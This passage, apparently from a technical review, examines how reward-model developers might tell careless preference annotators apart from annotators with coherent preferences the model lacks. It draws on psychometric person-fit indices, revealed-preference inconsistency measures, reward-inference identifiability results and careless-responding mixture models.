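self-agreement = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

With γ = 1, ρ is ½ and self-agreement is 67%. With pure noise it is 50%, however large the noise.

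To find out how many repeated pairs this takes, suppose the developers want to wrongly credit a pure-noise annotator with a hidden preference only 5% of the time (a one-sided test) and to detect a real one 80% of the time. If p is the self-agreement they hope to detect, the usual approximation is

n = [1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

| Weight of the missing feature (γ) | Reward coefficient shrinks to | Self-agreement | Repeated pairs per annotator |
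|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 56% | 375 |
| 1 | 71% | 67% | 54 |
| 2 | 45% | 80% | 16 |

For the middle row, an exact test needs a few more repeats, about 58. That is a lot to ask of one annotator, and weaker preferences would take too many repeats to detect in practice. Spreading 54 repeats over many annotators would be easier, but it would test only whether the group as a whole has stable preferences that the model lacks.

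Pairs with unequal rewards are less efficient for telling the two annotators apart. Suppose each annotator would pick the favoured response 80% of the time. The noisy annotator repeats their first answer on 68% of repeats, and the annotator who responds to a feature the reward model lacks (again with γ = 1) does so on 77%. Distinguishing these rates takes about 140 repeated pairs.

The calculation assumes that the second answer is a fresh judgement. Someone who remembers their first answer will agree with it too often, and someone who always clicks the left-hand response will agree every time unless the developers swap the order. Self-agreement of 50% on equal-reward pairs is not by itself evidence of carelessness, because an attentive annotator who values exactly what the model values has no reason to prefer either response and will also score 50%. Self-agreement is more informative when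 the annotator has a low β̂. A score near 50% then suggests noise, and a higher score suggests something stable that the model has missed.

### Contradictions that no reward function could remove

Economists can split misfit into two parts. *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences* (Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, 2014) analyzes people's choices of bundles of goods under a budget. Each choice reveals that the person likes the chosen bundle at least as much as any other they could have afforded. If these revealed preferences contradict each other by running in a circle, no utility function can account for them. If they don't, some utility function accounts for them all, as Afriat proved in 1967.

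For any particular utility function, Halevy and colleagues measure misfit by how much they would have to shrink the budgets until the function no longer ranked anything affordable above the chosen bundle. They prove that the smallest misfit any utility function can achieve (it need only be continuous and never fully satisfied) equals an older index due to Varian, the least shrinkage that breaks every circle. This part of the misfit is inconsistency, which belongs to the person. Researchers usually restrict themselves to a family of simple formulas, and even the best member of the family may fit worse than that. The excess is misspecification:

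misfit of the family = inconsistency + misspecification.

They applied this to an experiment in which 47 people each made 50 investment choices. Twelve people never contradicted themselves, so any misfit in their data is misspecification. For the others, Varian's index is hard to compute, and the algorithm overestimates it. The resulting estimate of misspecification is therefore too low, and sometimes negative.

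A version for pairwise choices can count ignored choices rather than shrink budgets. If an arrow runs from each rejected response to the chosen one, some reward function reproduces all the choices if and only if the arrows contain no cycle. Inconsistency is then the smallest number of choices the developers must ignore to break every cycle. Suppose an annotator makes 30 comparisons among ten responses to one prompt, the best function in the hypothesis space gets nine wrong, and ignoring four choices would break every cycle. Inconsistency accounts for four of the nine errors, and a richer reward model could remove the other five.

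This is close to what a developer would want, but ordinary preference data can't provide it. When no response appears in two pairs, the arrows never connect, so they can't form a cycle. Scoring every chosen response 1 and every rejected one 0 reproduces any annotator's choices, even those made by coin flip. The measured inconsistency is therefore always zero, and the method attributes all of annotator A's misfit to the reward model, as it does B's.

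Developers therefore have to reuse responses. Opposite answers to a repeated pair form the shortest possible cycle, and someone answering at random produces such a cycle half the time. Comparing three responses in all three pairings takes one more judgement and detects random answering only a quarter of the time, although annotators' memory of earlier answers is less of a problem. Either way, the count of inconsistent choices is a minimum, because some random answers happen to fit a ranking and the decomposition counts them as misspecification. Halevy and colleagues include no model of random error to correct for this.

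A cycle isn't always an error either. An annotator might apply one standard to some comparisons and another standard to the rest. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, asks when an analyst can distinguish several preferences from one preference with mistakes. The proposal is to choose the number of preferences k that minimises

k + λ × (choices that none of the k preferences explains).

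Adding another preference is worthwhile only if it explains at least 1/λ more choices. In Liang's example, diners rank ten dishes one way when frog legs are on the menu and the opposite way otherwise, and the diners sometimes make mistakes. One ranking leaves 53% of choices unexplained, two leave 7% and three leave 4%. The large drop from one ranking to two and the small drop from two to three suggest two real preferences plus noise.

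Liang proves that, for a suitable λ, the probability that this procedure finds the true number of preferences approaches 1 as the data grow. The proof requires that the preferences conflict often enough in the observed choices and that errors are rare. With five preferences, the error rate can't exceed about 10%. As with repeated pairs, the procedure can separate the two because a second preference produces the same inconsistencies repeatedly, while errors follow no stable pattern.

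This method also fails on pairwise data. A ranking and its reverse together explain every possible choice between two responses, because one of them always favours the response the annotator picked. Adding a second ranking can therefore always leave no choices unexplained, and an annotator who sees pairs twice and chooses at random can look like someone with two opposite preferences. The theorem rules this case out only by assuming that errors are rare. Asking annotators to pick the best of four responses would help if the same sets of four recur, because two rankings can explain at most two of the four possible picks from each set.

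Even then, the method recovers the number of preferences but not their content, because different sets of preferences can have the same implications for choice. Liang shows that, under further conditions, an analyst can recover the preferences themselves by also recording the context of each choice.

### A stable bias and a value

An annotator with a stable bias agrees with themselves on repeated pairs and may produce no cycles. Suppose the log-odds of picking a response are v + b, where v is how much better the annotator really thinks it is and b is the constant effect of a bias. Repeating a pair often enough reveals the sum but cannot separate v from b.

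Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's reward function. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, laziness and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the reward is. More data can't help, since the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

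Three different explanations predict the same response for every choice annotator B makes. B might want short answers and choose them competently. B might want just what the reward model measures, but lose patience with long answers and reject them. Or B might want long answers but always pick the response B likes less.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd accounts like the third. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and a reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that follows the behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does, with a planner that maximises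 it. And for any sensible pair (p, R), there is a pair (−p, −R), describing a person who wants the opposite and acts against that want, whose program is longer by only a couple of minus signs.

The last step, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, is only a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the paper. The paper's argument for it is that a sensible account must specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway people's valuations of chocolate more than of wine. This shows that the account is complex, but it doesn't show that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. The shortest program that produces B's choices may well compute them from B's actual wants and weaknesses. The absurd pairs, which are built from the behaviour, would then have no advantage in simplicity. A similar construction is possible in physics, where a "law" could simply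 list everything that happens, yet preferring simple laws has served physicists well.

The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because it has nearly the same complexity as the sensible one. This tie matters because a reward is also a target for training, and an AI system trained on R will behave very differently from one trained on −R. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, notes that such a tie is harmless in physics, where either of two theories will do if they always make the same predictions.

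However, nobody infers preferences without assumptions, and reward modelling already makes a strong one. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the Bradley–Terry formula is a planner whose only mistakes are random. Once developers adopt that planner, anything repeatable in B's choices is a value by definition. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that an observer who assumes this kind of noisy rationality can bound the error in the inferred reward. An observer who assumes only that the agent's average regret vanishes as it learns can, in general, infer only which action the agent likes best in each situation.

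The assumption is false for people, so the important question is how much harm a slightly wrong model of the human does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a discouraging answer and an encouraging one. When actions vary continuously, they can construct a human who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation, yet whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction is contrived, since it changes the human's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. Their positive result requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards by at least some amount c in every direction as the reward parameters change. Then

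expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the true and assumed human.

The divergence is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so a better model of the human gives a tighter limit on the error. In experiments with grid mazes, a lunar-landing game and real human demonstrations, small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the reward.

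This result is reassuring about small errors, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because it assumes that the data identify a unique true reward. The curvature condition also keeps the bound from carrying over directly to reward models. A single comparison gives no information about parameter changes that leave its reward gap unchanged, so with more than one parameter, some directions have no curvature.

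Some systematic human errors can badly mislead reward inference. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they are the only ones the shopper notices. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger pack concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. In the paper's simulations, wrong assumptions about the available options often made no difference to the robot's behaviour, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward. The same problem can arise in preference comparisons, because developers know which two responses were on the screen but not how much of each the annotator read. An annotator who reads only the opening paragraphs will consistently compare the openings rather than the full responses.

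Developers can do better if they know the true reward in some cases. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes methods that use such cases to learn how people turn rewards into behaviour, then apply what was learned where the reward is unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about beliefs. Choices alone don't determine both what people want and what they expect to happen, but if a player serving in a game wants only to win, the player's choices help to reveal those expectations. For annotators, the known cases could be pairs in which one response is demonstrably correct. If B rejects the correct response whenever it is long, B has a bias, at least by the standard of correctness. Applying this conclusion to pairs without a right answer assumes that B judges them in the same way.

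Experiments on the annotator can expose certain biases too. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who learns by trial and error but misperceives the results. Suppose the user recognizes 90% of successes but mistakes 20% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time then appears to succeed 55% of the time, and the user behaves exactly like an unbiased person in a world where it really does. No amount of watching the user's actions can distinguish the two cases.

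Confirmation bias is different because the distortion depends on what the user already believes. If the experimenter makes a favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a sufficiently confident biased user explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of forced failures identifies such a user with any desired accuracy. The same test can fail when the distortion is fixed. A user who misses some successes but recognises every failure sees the forced failures just as an unbiased user does, so both give up the option. An annotator's fixed liking for a confident tone may be just as hard to detect.

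The remaining option is to assume something about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they think people must share many of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational. For B, the obvious assumption is that a preference counts as a value if B endorses it after reflection. But they warn against simply deferring to people's views of their own rationality, because even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

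## Simulation tests of person-fit indices under right and wrong models

Nobody can be sure which people in a real dataset answered carelessly, so most evidence about person-fit indices comes from simulated respondents. A researcher generates answers from a chosen model, then alters some respondents' answers, for example by replacing a fifth of them with coin flips. The researcher then calculates the index for everyone. The false alarm rate is the share of unaltered respondents that the index flags, and the power is the share of altered respondents that it flags.

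In most of these studies, the researcher evaluates the answers with the same model that generated them, so any systematic misfit comes from the respondent. Developers of a reward model can't assume their model is correct. Results under a correct model are still useful, because an index that fails there is unlikely to work under a wrong one.

### Results under a correct model

In the best-known comparison, Karabatsos (2003) tested 36 indices on simulated Rasch data with five types of aberrant answering, four proportions of aberrant respondents and three test lengths. Karabatsos measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen aberrant respondent looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A useless index scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Beck, Albano and Smith (2019) summarise the results in *Person-Fit as an Index of Inattentive Responding*.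 HT was the most accurate index overall, and U3, a relative of the Guttman count, was best at detecting random answers. The lz index was acceptable but less accurate than either. Detection became harder as the proportion of aberrant respondents rose.

HT's lead depends on test length and on how accuracy is measured. *Adjusted Rasch person-fit statistics* reports that HT clearly beat four model-based indices on tests of 20 and 30 items, but not on tests of 10. Sinharay objected in 2017 that Karabatsos had pooled the simulated datasets before measuring accuracy, and found that indices like HT do less well when accuracy is measured within each dataset. That is the fairer test for developers, who have only one dataset. Karabatsos's cutoff for HT, 0.22, may also not suit other data. Linacre, in *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic*, suggests that analysts may need a small simulation to find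 the right cutoff for their own data.

Beck and colleagues also tried five measures on about 5,200 real questionnaires, in which undergraduates reported their attitudes to mathematics. One item told students to choose option 4, and the researchers treated any other answer as a sign of inattention. HT had an AUC of 0.66, while lz had an AUC of about 0.60, no better than the time a student took to finish the questionnaire. U3 and the normed Guttman count scored about 0.51, almost the same as guessing.

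The criterion explains part of this drop from the simulations. Someone answering at random passes the item one time in five by picking option 4, and *More than just noise* points out that some people fail such an item out of confusion or deliberate refusal. The questionnaire's measurement model also fitted the answers poorly, so the indices measured students against a doubtful standard.

The mix of easy and hard items matters as much as the choice of index. In *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007) simulated a 121-item test and gave some examinees the right answers to 36 randomly chosen items, as if they had stolen part of the answer key. When item difficulty ranged from −2.7 to 2.7, lz caught 96% of the cheaters with an ability of −1. When all the items were easy (−2.7 to −1), it caught only 0.07% of them, although it flagged 5% of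 honest examinees.

This happens because a correct answer raises lz whenever the model gives it a probability above 0.5. On the easy test, examinees would probably have got every stolen answer right anyway, so cheating made their answers look more normal than honest work would have. In the β formula for annotators, the response that the reward model favours always has a probability of at least 0.5, so every agreement with the reward model raises lz. If the reward model has learned to favour length, an annotator who picks the longer response without reading either will get an excellent score.

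Person-fit indices can also miss guessing. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* simulated examinees who guessed on some of the harder items in a 40-item test, with a 0.2 chance of success. Under the Rasch model, lz had the least power to detect guessing by examinees with an ability of −2. The model already gave them an average success probability of 0.22, so guessing barely changed their results.

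These figures also depend on whether the analyst knows the respondent's ability. Armstrong and colleagues took examinees of average ability and changed 18 answers so that most of them were wrong. lz flagged 84% of these examinees when the analyst knew their true ability, but only 53% when the analyst estimated it from the changed answers, because the estimate shifted to fit those answers and hid part of the misfit.

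### Random answers and faking on pairwise tests

Unidimensional pairwise preference tests measure personality by showing respondents two statements about the same trait, such as sociability, and asking which describes them better. *Detecting Aberrant Responding on Unidimensional Pairwise Preference Tests* (Lee, 2013) examined how well lz works in this format, which closely resembles reward-model data. Lee, Stark and Chernyshenko published the study as a journal article the following year.

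The simulations use a model that Zinnes and Griggs proposed in 1974. Each respondent has a position θ on the trait, and each statement has a position μ. The respondent picks whichever statement seems closer, but perceives all three positions with some random error. The probability of choosing statement s over statement t is

P(s over t) = Φ(a)Φ(b) + [1 − Φ(a)][1 − Φ(b)],

where a = (2θ − μₛ − μₜ)/√3 and b = μₛ − μₜ.

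Φ(b) is the chance that s seems the higher of the two statements, and Φ(a) is the chance that the respondent seems above the midpoint between them. The respondent chooses s if both are true or if neither is. A respondent at 0 picks a statement at 0 over one at 2 with probability 0.86.

Lee varied the length of the test, how much information its pairs gave about the trait, and the share of answers that were aberrant (20%, 50% or 100%). Some simulated respondents answered at random, and others faked, answering so as to look good.

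lz was highly effective against random answering. Its power approached 1.0 on long tests with informative pairs, and it did no worse when Lee estimated the positions of the statements from the data instead of using the true ones. Cutoffs from the normal curve worked nearly as well as simulated cutoffs. Against faking, lz was ineffective, and when respondents faked every answer its power approached zero.

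The Zinnes–Griggs formula shows why the two results can differ so much. A quarter of the time, someone answering at random picks a statement at 2 over one at 0 and also a statement at −2 over one at 0. No value of θ gives those two choices together a probability above about 2%, and such conflicts accumulate over a long test. A respondent at 0 who pretends to be at 2 picks the statement at 2 over the one at 0, and the one at 0 over the one at −2. Someone who really is at 2 would make both choices with probability 84%, so the estimate of θ moves to 2 and the answers look normal.

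Power near zero is below the usual 5% false alarm rate, so the fakers apparently looked more normal than honest respondents. Judging by Armstrong and colleagues' easy test, this may be because a faker who always picks the more flattering statement has none of the inconsistency that the model predicts for an honest person.

In these simulations, lz therefore detected inconsistency, but a respondent could be insincere without being inconsistent. Like the faker, an annotator who chooses what the guidelines seem to favor, or what other annotators would probably choose, will fit the reward model very well.

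A sincere annotator with an unusual but coherent preference will escape being flagged only if the model has a parameter for that preference. Lee's fakers moved along the one trait that the test measured, so the estimate of θ could shift with them. Annotator B's dislike of long answers is just as coherent, but the reward model in the ten-pair example has no parameter for length, and B got the same lz score as the coin-flipper. With fixed rewards and a fixed β, no estimate can adjust to any annotator.

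Kim and Moses (2018), in *The Impact of Aberrant Responses and Detection in Forced‐Choice Noncognitive Assessment*, simulated tests that measure several traits. A pair could set a statement about one trait against a statement about another, much as an annotator may have to weigh accuracy against brevity. For some respondents, upwards of 20–30% of the answers were faked, random or mechanical. Calculating lz separately for each trait caught more of these respondents than a single overall lz, but it also misclassified many honest people.

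Part of that problem comes from running several tests. If an analyst runs five independent tests, each with a 5% cutoff, 23% of honest people will fail at least one. Dividing an annotator's pairs by length separated A from B in the ten-pair example, but developers who also divide them by tone, format and topic will find many more differences that arise by chance.

### Results under a wrong model

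In *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification*, Hong, Monroe and Falk generated answers from one item model and deliberately analysed them with a different one. For some combinations, the false alarm rate was fairly accurate across all respondents but greatly inflated at particular trait levels. People with extreme trait values were the most likely to be affected.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose ten hard multiple-choice items are far beyond a weak examinee, who guesses and has a 0.2 chance of getting each one right. The analyst's model does not allow for guessing and puts the chance at 0.05. Two correct answers are enough to push lz on these items below −1.645. Under the model, 9% of such examinees should get two or more right, but 62% actually will. In practice, estimating the item difficulties and the examinee's ability from the same data would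 hide some of this gap. A strong examinee rarely needs to guess, so models with and without guessing give nearly the same probabilities for that person.

The overall false-alarm rate can hide this. If lz flags 3% of the honest people in the middle nine-tenths of the population and 23% of those in the remaining tenth, the average is exactly 5%. An analyst who checked only the average would think the cutoff was working, even though almost half of the false alarms would come from that tenth.

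When a reward model is fitted to the average rater, annotators whose tastes are far from that average are at risk of being wrongly flagged. A false alarm rate of 5% across a whole workforce is therefore weak evidence that the index is safe for everyone in it. Developers would have to check the rate within groups, which requires some idea of which groups might differ.

Indices that use no fitted model don't avoid the problem. Reimers, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of Nonparametric Person-Fit Statistics with Unfolding versus Dominance Response Models*, applied four such indices to data simulated from dominance and ideal-point models. Dominance models, which suit exams, assume that more of the trait never lowers the chance of passing or endorsing an item. Under an ideal-point model (also called an unfolding model), people endorse statements close to their own position and reject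 those too far away in either direction. For example, "I enjoy a quiet dinner with a few friends" may appeal to moderately sociable people but not to recluses or lovers of big parties. On the ideal-point data, the power of all four indices was below 0.25 and the false alarm rate was slightly higher.

Indices based on Guttman errors assume that everyone finds the same items easy, and ideal-point data violate that assumption. For example, suppose five statements sit at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in a population centred on 0. The statement at 0 is the most popular, followed by those at −1 and 1, and then those at −2 and 2. A perfectly consistent person at 2 endorses the statements at 1 and 2 and rejects the rest. This person makes three Guttman errors by rejecting the statement at 0 while endorsing two less popular ones, and rejecting the statement at −1 while endorsing the one at 2. Someone who endorses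 two statements at random makes only 2.4 errors on average, so the consistent person gets a worse score than the average random respondent.

Lee's respondents also had ideal points, but lz was based on a model that allowed for them, and it detected nearly all the random answering under good conditions. The Guttman count assumes that everyone shares one order of items, though it seems to assume less than that, and analysts may not notice when that assumption is false. Alzarouni and De Ayala, in *Assessing Model Fit of the Generalized Graded Unfolding Model*, note that researchers have used fit checks less with ideal-point models.

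People often prefer AI responses that fall between two extremes, such as too short and too long, or too blunt and too deferential. An annotator who wants two sentences where most people want two paragraphs will reject popular responses and accept unpopular ones. Under HT and the Guttman count, this pattern is a sign of aberrance.

### When careless people help to set the standard

In simulations with a correct model, the researcher often knows the true item parameters. In practice, analysts estimate them from data that include the careless respondents' answers. If enough respondents are careless, their answers shift the estimates, and careless answers become less improbable under the fitted model.

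Suppose careful annotators pick the favoured response in each of twenty pairs 90% of the time, and careless ones flip a coin. A reward model trained only on careful annotators predicts a 0.9 probability of picking the favoured response, and a coin-flipper who agrees with it on ten pairs gets an lz of −6.0. If 40% of the annotators in the training data are coin-flippers, the model predicts 0.74 and the same person gets −2.4. At 60%, it predicts 0.66 and the score is −1.5, so a 5% cutoff no longer flags the coin-flipper.

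Contamination can also distort discrimination estimates in models with more parameters. In pilot runs for *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz*, some items had negative estimated discrimination when more than 30% of examinees cheated, so greater ability appeared to lower the chance of a correct answer.

One remedy, tested in *Detection and Treatment of Careless Responses to Improve Item Parameter Estimation* (Patton, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), is to fit the model, remove everyone a person-fit index flags, refit the model to the rest, and repeat. In simulations, this caught nearly all extremely careless respondents and far more of the moderately careless ones than a single pass did, while the false alarm rate stayed close to its nominal level. It also removed much of the bias in the item parameter estimates and corrected their standard errors, which careless responses had made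 too small. Patton and colleagues recommend the procedure for tests of at least 20 items.

*An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* removes a person's most surprising answers, re-estimates their ability from the rest, and repeats this until the set of removed answers stops changing. It then calculates lz over all the answers, including the removed ones, using the final ability estimate so that the removed answers don't distort it. For examinees of average ability who had stolen the answers to the four hardest of 40 items, this raised the power from 0.31 to 0.91 with the least tolerant cutoff. When 5% of the examinees guessed and 10% cheated in one of two ways, the power rose less, from 0.33 to 0.49, and the false alarm rate rose from 4.0% to 5.8%.

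Both methods use the majority's answers to define a normal answer. That is reasonable if everyone else is careless, but it works badly for a minority with coherent preferences of its own. Suppose the favoured response is much longer than the other in ten of the twenty pairs. Four-fifths of the annotators pick the favoured response 90% of the time on all twenty pairs. The other fifth do the same on the ordinary pairs, but they dislike long answers and pick the favoured response only 10% of the time on the long pairs. The pooled probability of picking the favoured response on the long pairs is then 0.74. In the first round of cleaning, the minority's average lz is −2.6, and a cutoff of −1.645 removes about 90% of them but only about 1% of the majority.

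The refitted model then gives the long responses a probability of about 0.886. A minority member who accepted four of the long responses had an lz of −1.4 in the first round and was kept, but now scores −3.4 and is removed in the second. Once the whole minority has been removed, the model predicts 0.9 for every pair. Under this model, a typical minority member would score −6.0, the same as a coin-flipper, so each round of removals seems to confirm the one before.

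Removing single answers doesn't protect the minority either. At the two stricter of its three cutoffs, the method removes every rejection of a long response. It would then estimate the annotator's trait from the answers they share with the majority and count the other answers as evidence against the annotator.

The simulations of cleaning could not have revealed this loss because every simulated respondent either followed the model or behaved aberrantly. Their false alarm rate of near 5% was therefore not measured on competent people whom the model misrepresents. Maddox and Zumbo (2026) review research on aberrant answers since the 1940s and focus instead on what such answers can reveal about the factors behind test performance.

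A better fit after cleaning also doesn't prove that the cleaning removed the right people. In Beck and colleagues' larger sample, the comparative fit index, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.730 before cleaning. It rose to 0.749 when they dropped the 329 students who had failed the instructed item. When they instead dropped students using lz, with the cutoff that best predicted failure on that item, the index rose to 0.830, but they lost 1,835 of 3,505 students. Both lz and the method used to fit the model depend on the likelihood, so Beck and colleagues don't count the improvement as evidence that lz had found inattentive students. A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence for the same reason if developers have cleaned those comparisons too.

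*Careless responding detection revisited* distinguishes three ways that careless answers can be inconsistent: with the respondent's own answers to similar items, with the answers of careful people in general, and with the measurement model. The annotators who dislike long answers are consistent with themselves, but their answers differ from those of careful people in general and don't fit the measurement model. A cleaning rule that removed people only if they also contradicted themselves would keep most of these annotators, but it would need enough similar comparisons from each person to detect a contradiction.

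## Mixture models that sort respondents into attentive and careless

A low person-fit score is grounds for rejecting a model for one person, but it doesn't provide an alternative model. Mixture models include one. The analyst specifies one model of attentive answering and another of careless answering, assumes that every respondent follows one of the two, and calculates which makes each respondent's answers more probable. The result is closer to what developers want to know about an annotator, but a respondent who fits neither model is still assigned to one of them.

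### Two models of answering

Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, set out a version for questionnaires with rating scales. Let xᵢⱼ be respondent i's answer to item j on a scale from 1 to 5. For an attentive respondent, the chance of answering k or higher depends on the respondent's trait θᵢ and on the item:

P(xᵢⱼ ≥ k | attentive) = σ(aⱼθᵢ + dⱼₖ).

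This is the two-parameter model with a separate easiness d for each step up the scale. The discrimination aⱼ is negative for reversed items, such as "I prefer to be alone" in a test of sociability. For a careless respondent, the item drops out:

P(xᵢⱼ ≥ k | careless) = σ(ζᵢ + dₖ).

The right-hand side no longer contains a j, so a careless respondent has the same chance of each answer on every item. That chance still depends on ζᵢ, the respondent's leaning towards high or low categories. If ζ hardly varies between careless people, they all answer at random with the same probabilities. If it varies widely and the steps dₖ lie far apart, each person gives the same answer to every item, which survey researchers call straightlining. Uglanova and colleagues intend the careless class to cover both behaviours and anything in between.

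An annotator comparing two AI responses can choose only left or right. An attentive annotator picks the left response with probability σ(β(r_left − r_right)), and a careless one with probability σ(ζ + d), whatever the responses contain. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the reward gap. Showing them in random order therefore helps distinguish an attentive annotator, whose clicks change sides with the order, from someone who always clicks left, just as reversed items do in a questionnaire.

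### Estimation and posterior probabilities

The analyst doesn't know who is careless, what share π of respondents is careless, or what the item parameters are. The usual way to estimate all of these together is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from guessed parameters and uses Bayes' rule to calculate each respondent's posterior probability of being careless:

P(careless | answers) = πC / [πC + (1 − π)T].

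Here C is the probability of all the respondent's answers under the careless model, averaged over ζ, and T is the same probability under the attentive model, averaged over θ. The algorithm then re-estimates each class's model, weighting each respondent by the posterior probability of belonging to that class. The new π is the average posterior. The two steps repeat until the fit stops improving. Because the algorithm can get stuck at a local optimum, Uglanova and colleagues ran it from 25 random starting points and kept the result with the highest likelihood.

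In the ten-pair example, suppose that 10% of annotators are careless and agree with the reward model half of the time, while the other 90% form a standard class and agree with it 80% of the time. Annotator A (the coin-flipper) and annotator B (who dislikes long answers) each agreed with it on five of the ten pairs. The probability of either annotator's picks is 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or 0.000105, under the standard class (T) and 0.5¹⁰, or 0.000977, under the careless class (C). The picks are about nine times as probable under the careless class, but the standard class is nine times as large. The posterior probability of carelessness is therefore 51% for both annotators.

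This result is more cautious than the one lz gave, and it shows that ten pairs provide little evidence about random clicking. Other kinds of carelessness are much easier to detect. Suppose a third annotator clicked left on all ten pairs, and the favoured response was on the left in five of them, so this annotator also agreed with the reward model five times. If the careless class consists of people who choose a side and stay with it, ten clicks on the left have a probability of ½ in that class, and the posterior probability of carelessness rises to 99.8%.

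### Other versions of the model

Van Laar and Braeken's model, which *Accounting for careless and insufficient effort responding in large-scale survey data* reviews, leaves out ζ and treats careless answers as uniformly random. It has no class for people who tick the same box throughout. *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection in Visual Analogue Scale* (Zhang, Domingue and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to sliders and uses Bayesian estimation, which puts prior distributions on the parameters. Some other versions add response times.

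Factor mixtures treat answers as continuous quantities. *Detecting non-content-based response styles in survey data* (Arias, Ponce and colleagues, 2023) models an answer as an intercept plus a loading times the trait, plus error. Each item has its own intercept and loading in the attentive class, but all items share one intercept and one loading in the careless class, because respondents who don't read the items can't respond to differences between them. Uglanova and colleagues object that a linear model cannot represent differences in the shape of the answer distribution, such as a bell curve for attentive respondents and a flat distribution for careless ones.

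Rost's mixture Rasch model, from 1990, doesn't describe any class in advance:

P(respondent passes item i) = Σ π_g σ(θ_g − b_ig), summed over the classes g.

Each class has its own difficulty b for every item. *Psychometric Modeling to Identify Examinees' Strategy Differences during Testing* explains that people whose answers don't match the difficulties in their class form a new class, with its own difficulties. The analyst fits a model with one class, then two, then three, and usually chooses between them with an information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for extra parameters from the fit. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a heavier penalty than Akaike's (AIC) in all but tiny samples. The analyst looks at the difficulties only after choosing a model, to decide what sort of people each class contains. *Sample Size Requirements for Applying Mixed Polytomous Item Response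 Models* lists some studies that found classes with qualitatively different traits or attitudes, and others where the classes differed in how they used the response scale.

A model with a predefined careless class can only classify annotator B as attentive or careless. Rost's model could in principle find a class of people like B, but it could also produce classes that don't correspond to any real group.

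### How accurate the sorting is when the model is right

Uglanova and colleagues tested their model on simulated questionnaires with 500 respondents, 10% of them careless, and 5, 10 or 20 items measuring a single trait. The careless respondents were straightliners, people with a preferred category, people answering at random, or an equal mix of the last two. The researchers also varied whether 40% or none of the items were reversed, whether the items differed a little or a lot in easiness, and whether their discrimination was weak (0.5) or strong (2). They generated 200 datasets for each combination.

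The model classified more than 90% of attentive respondents correctly in every condition. But misclassifying 10% of the 450 attentive respondents would put 45 of them in the careless class, almost as many as there were careless respondents.

Power varied much more. It rose with the number of items for every type of carelessness and was generally higher with reversed items. A wide spread of item easiness made random answering and category preferences easier to detect, since attentive people then answer different items differently. Straightliners were hard to detect when no items were reversed, and slightly harder when items discriminated strongly, because an attentive person also gives the same answer to questions that are nearly the same.

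The estimated share of careless respondents was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. With five similar items all worded the same way, the estimate approached 14% for types of careless responding other than straightlining. For straightliners it fell as low as 6%, and adding items made the underestimate larger.

Whether BIC selected one class or two also depended on the questionnaire. It always correctly selected one class when nobody was careless, and it always selected two when straightliners were present. With five items, it reliably detected category preferences only if the scale had both reversed items and a wide spread of item easiness, but with ten items either was enough. Detecting random answering required at least ten items or a wide spread of easiness.

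To sort individuals, Uglanova and colleagues recommend at least ten items with mixed wording and varied easiness, or at least 20 varied items if none are reversed. By analogy, developers would want each annotator to judge at least that many pairs, in random order and with a range of reward gaps. They would probably need more pairs than that, because two-option comparisons carry less information than five-point ratings.

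### The test on four online platforms

Uglanova and colleagues then applied the model to a published dataset of 2,076 US adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), CloudResearch, Prolific and Qualtrics. The participants answered 50 items on the Big Five personality traits, ten per trait, half of them reversed. These were good conditions for the model by the standards of the simulation. The researchers fitted the model to each trait separately, so it could classify each person as careless on up to five traits.

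The share of respondents classed as careless ranged from 16.7% on Openness to 23.5% on Extraversion. The model put 62.4% of people in the attentive class on all five traits and 8.4% in the careless class on all five. If the five classifications had been independent, about 0.03% would have been classed as careless on all five, so the model picked up something stable about people.

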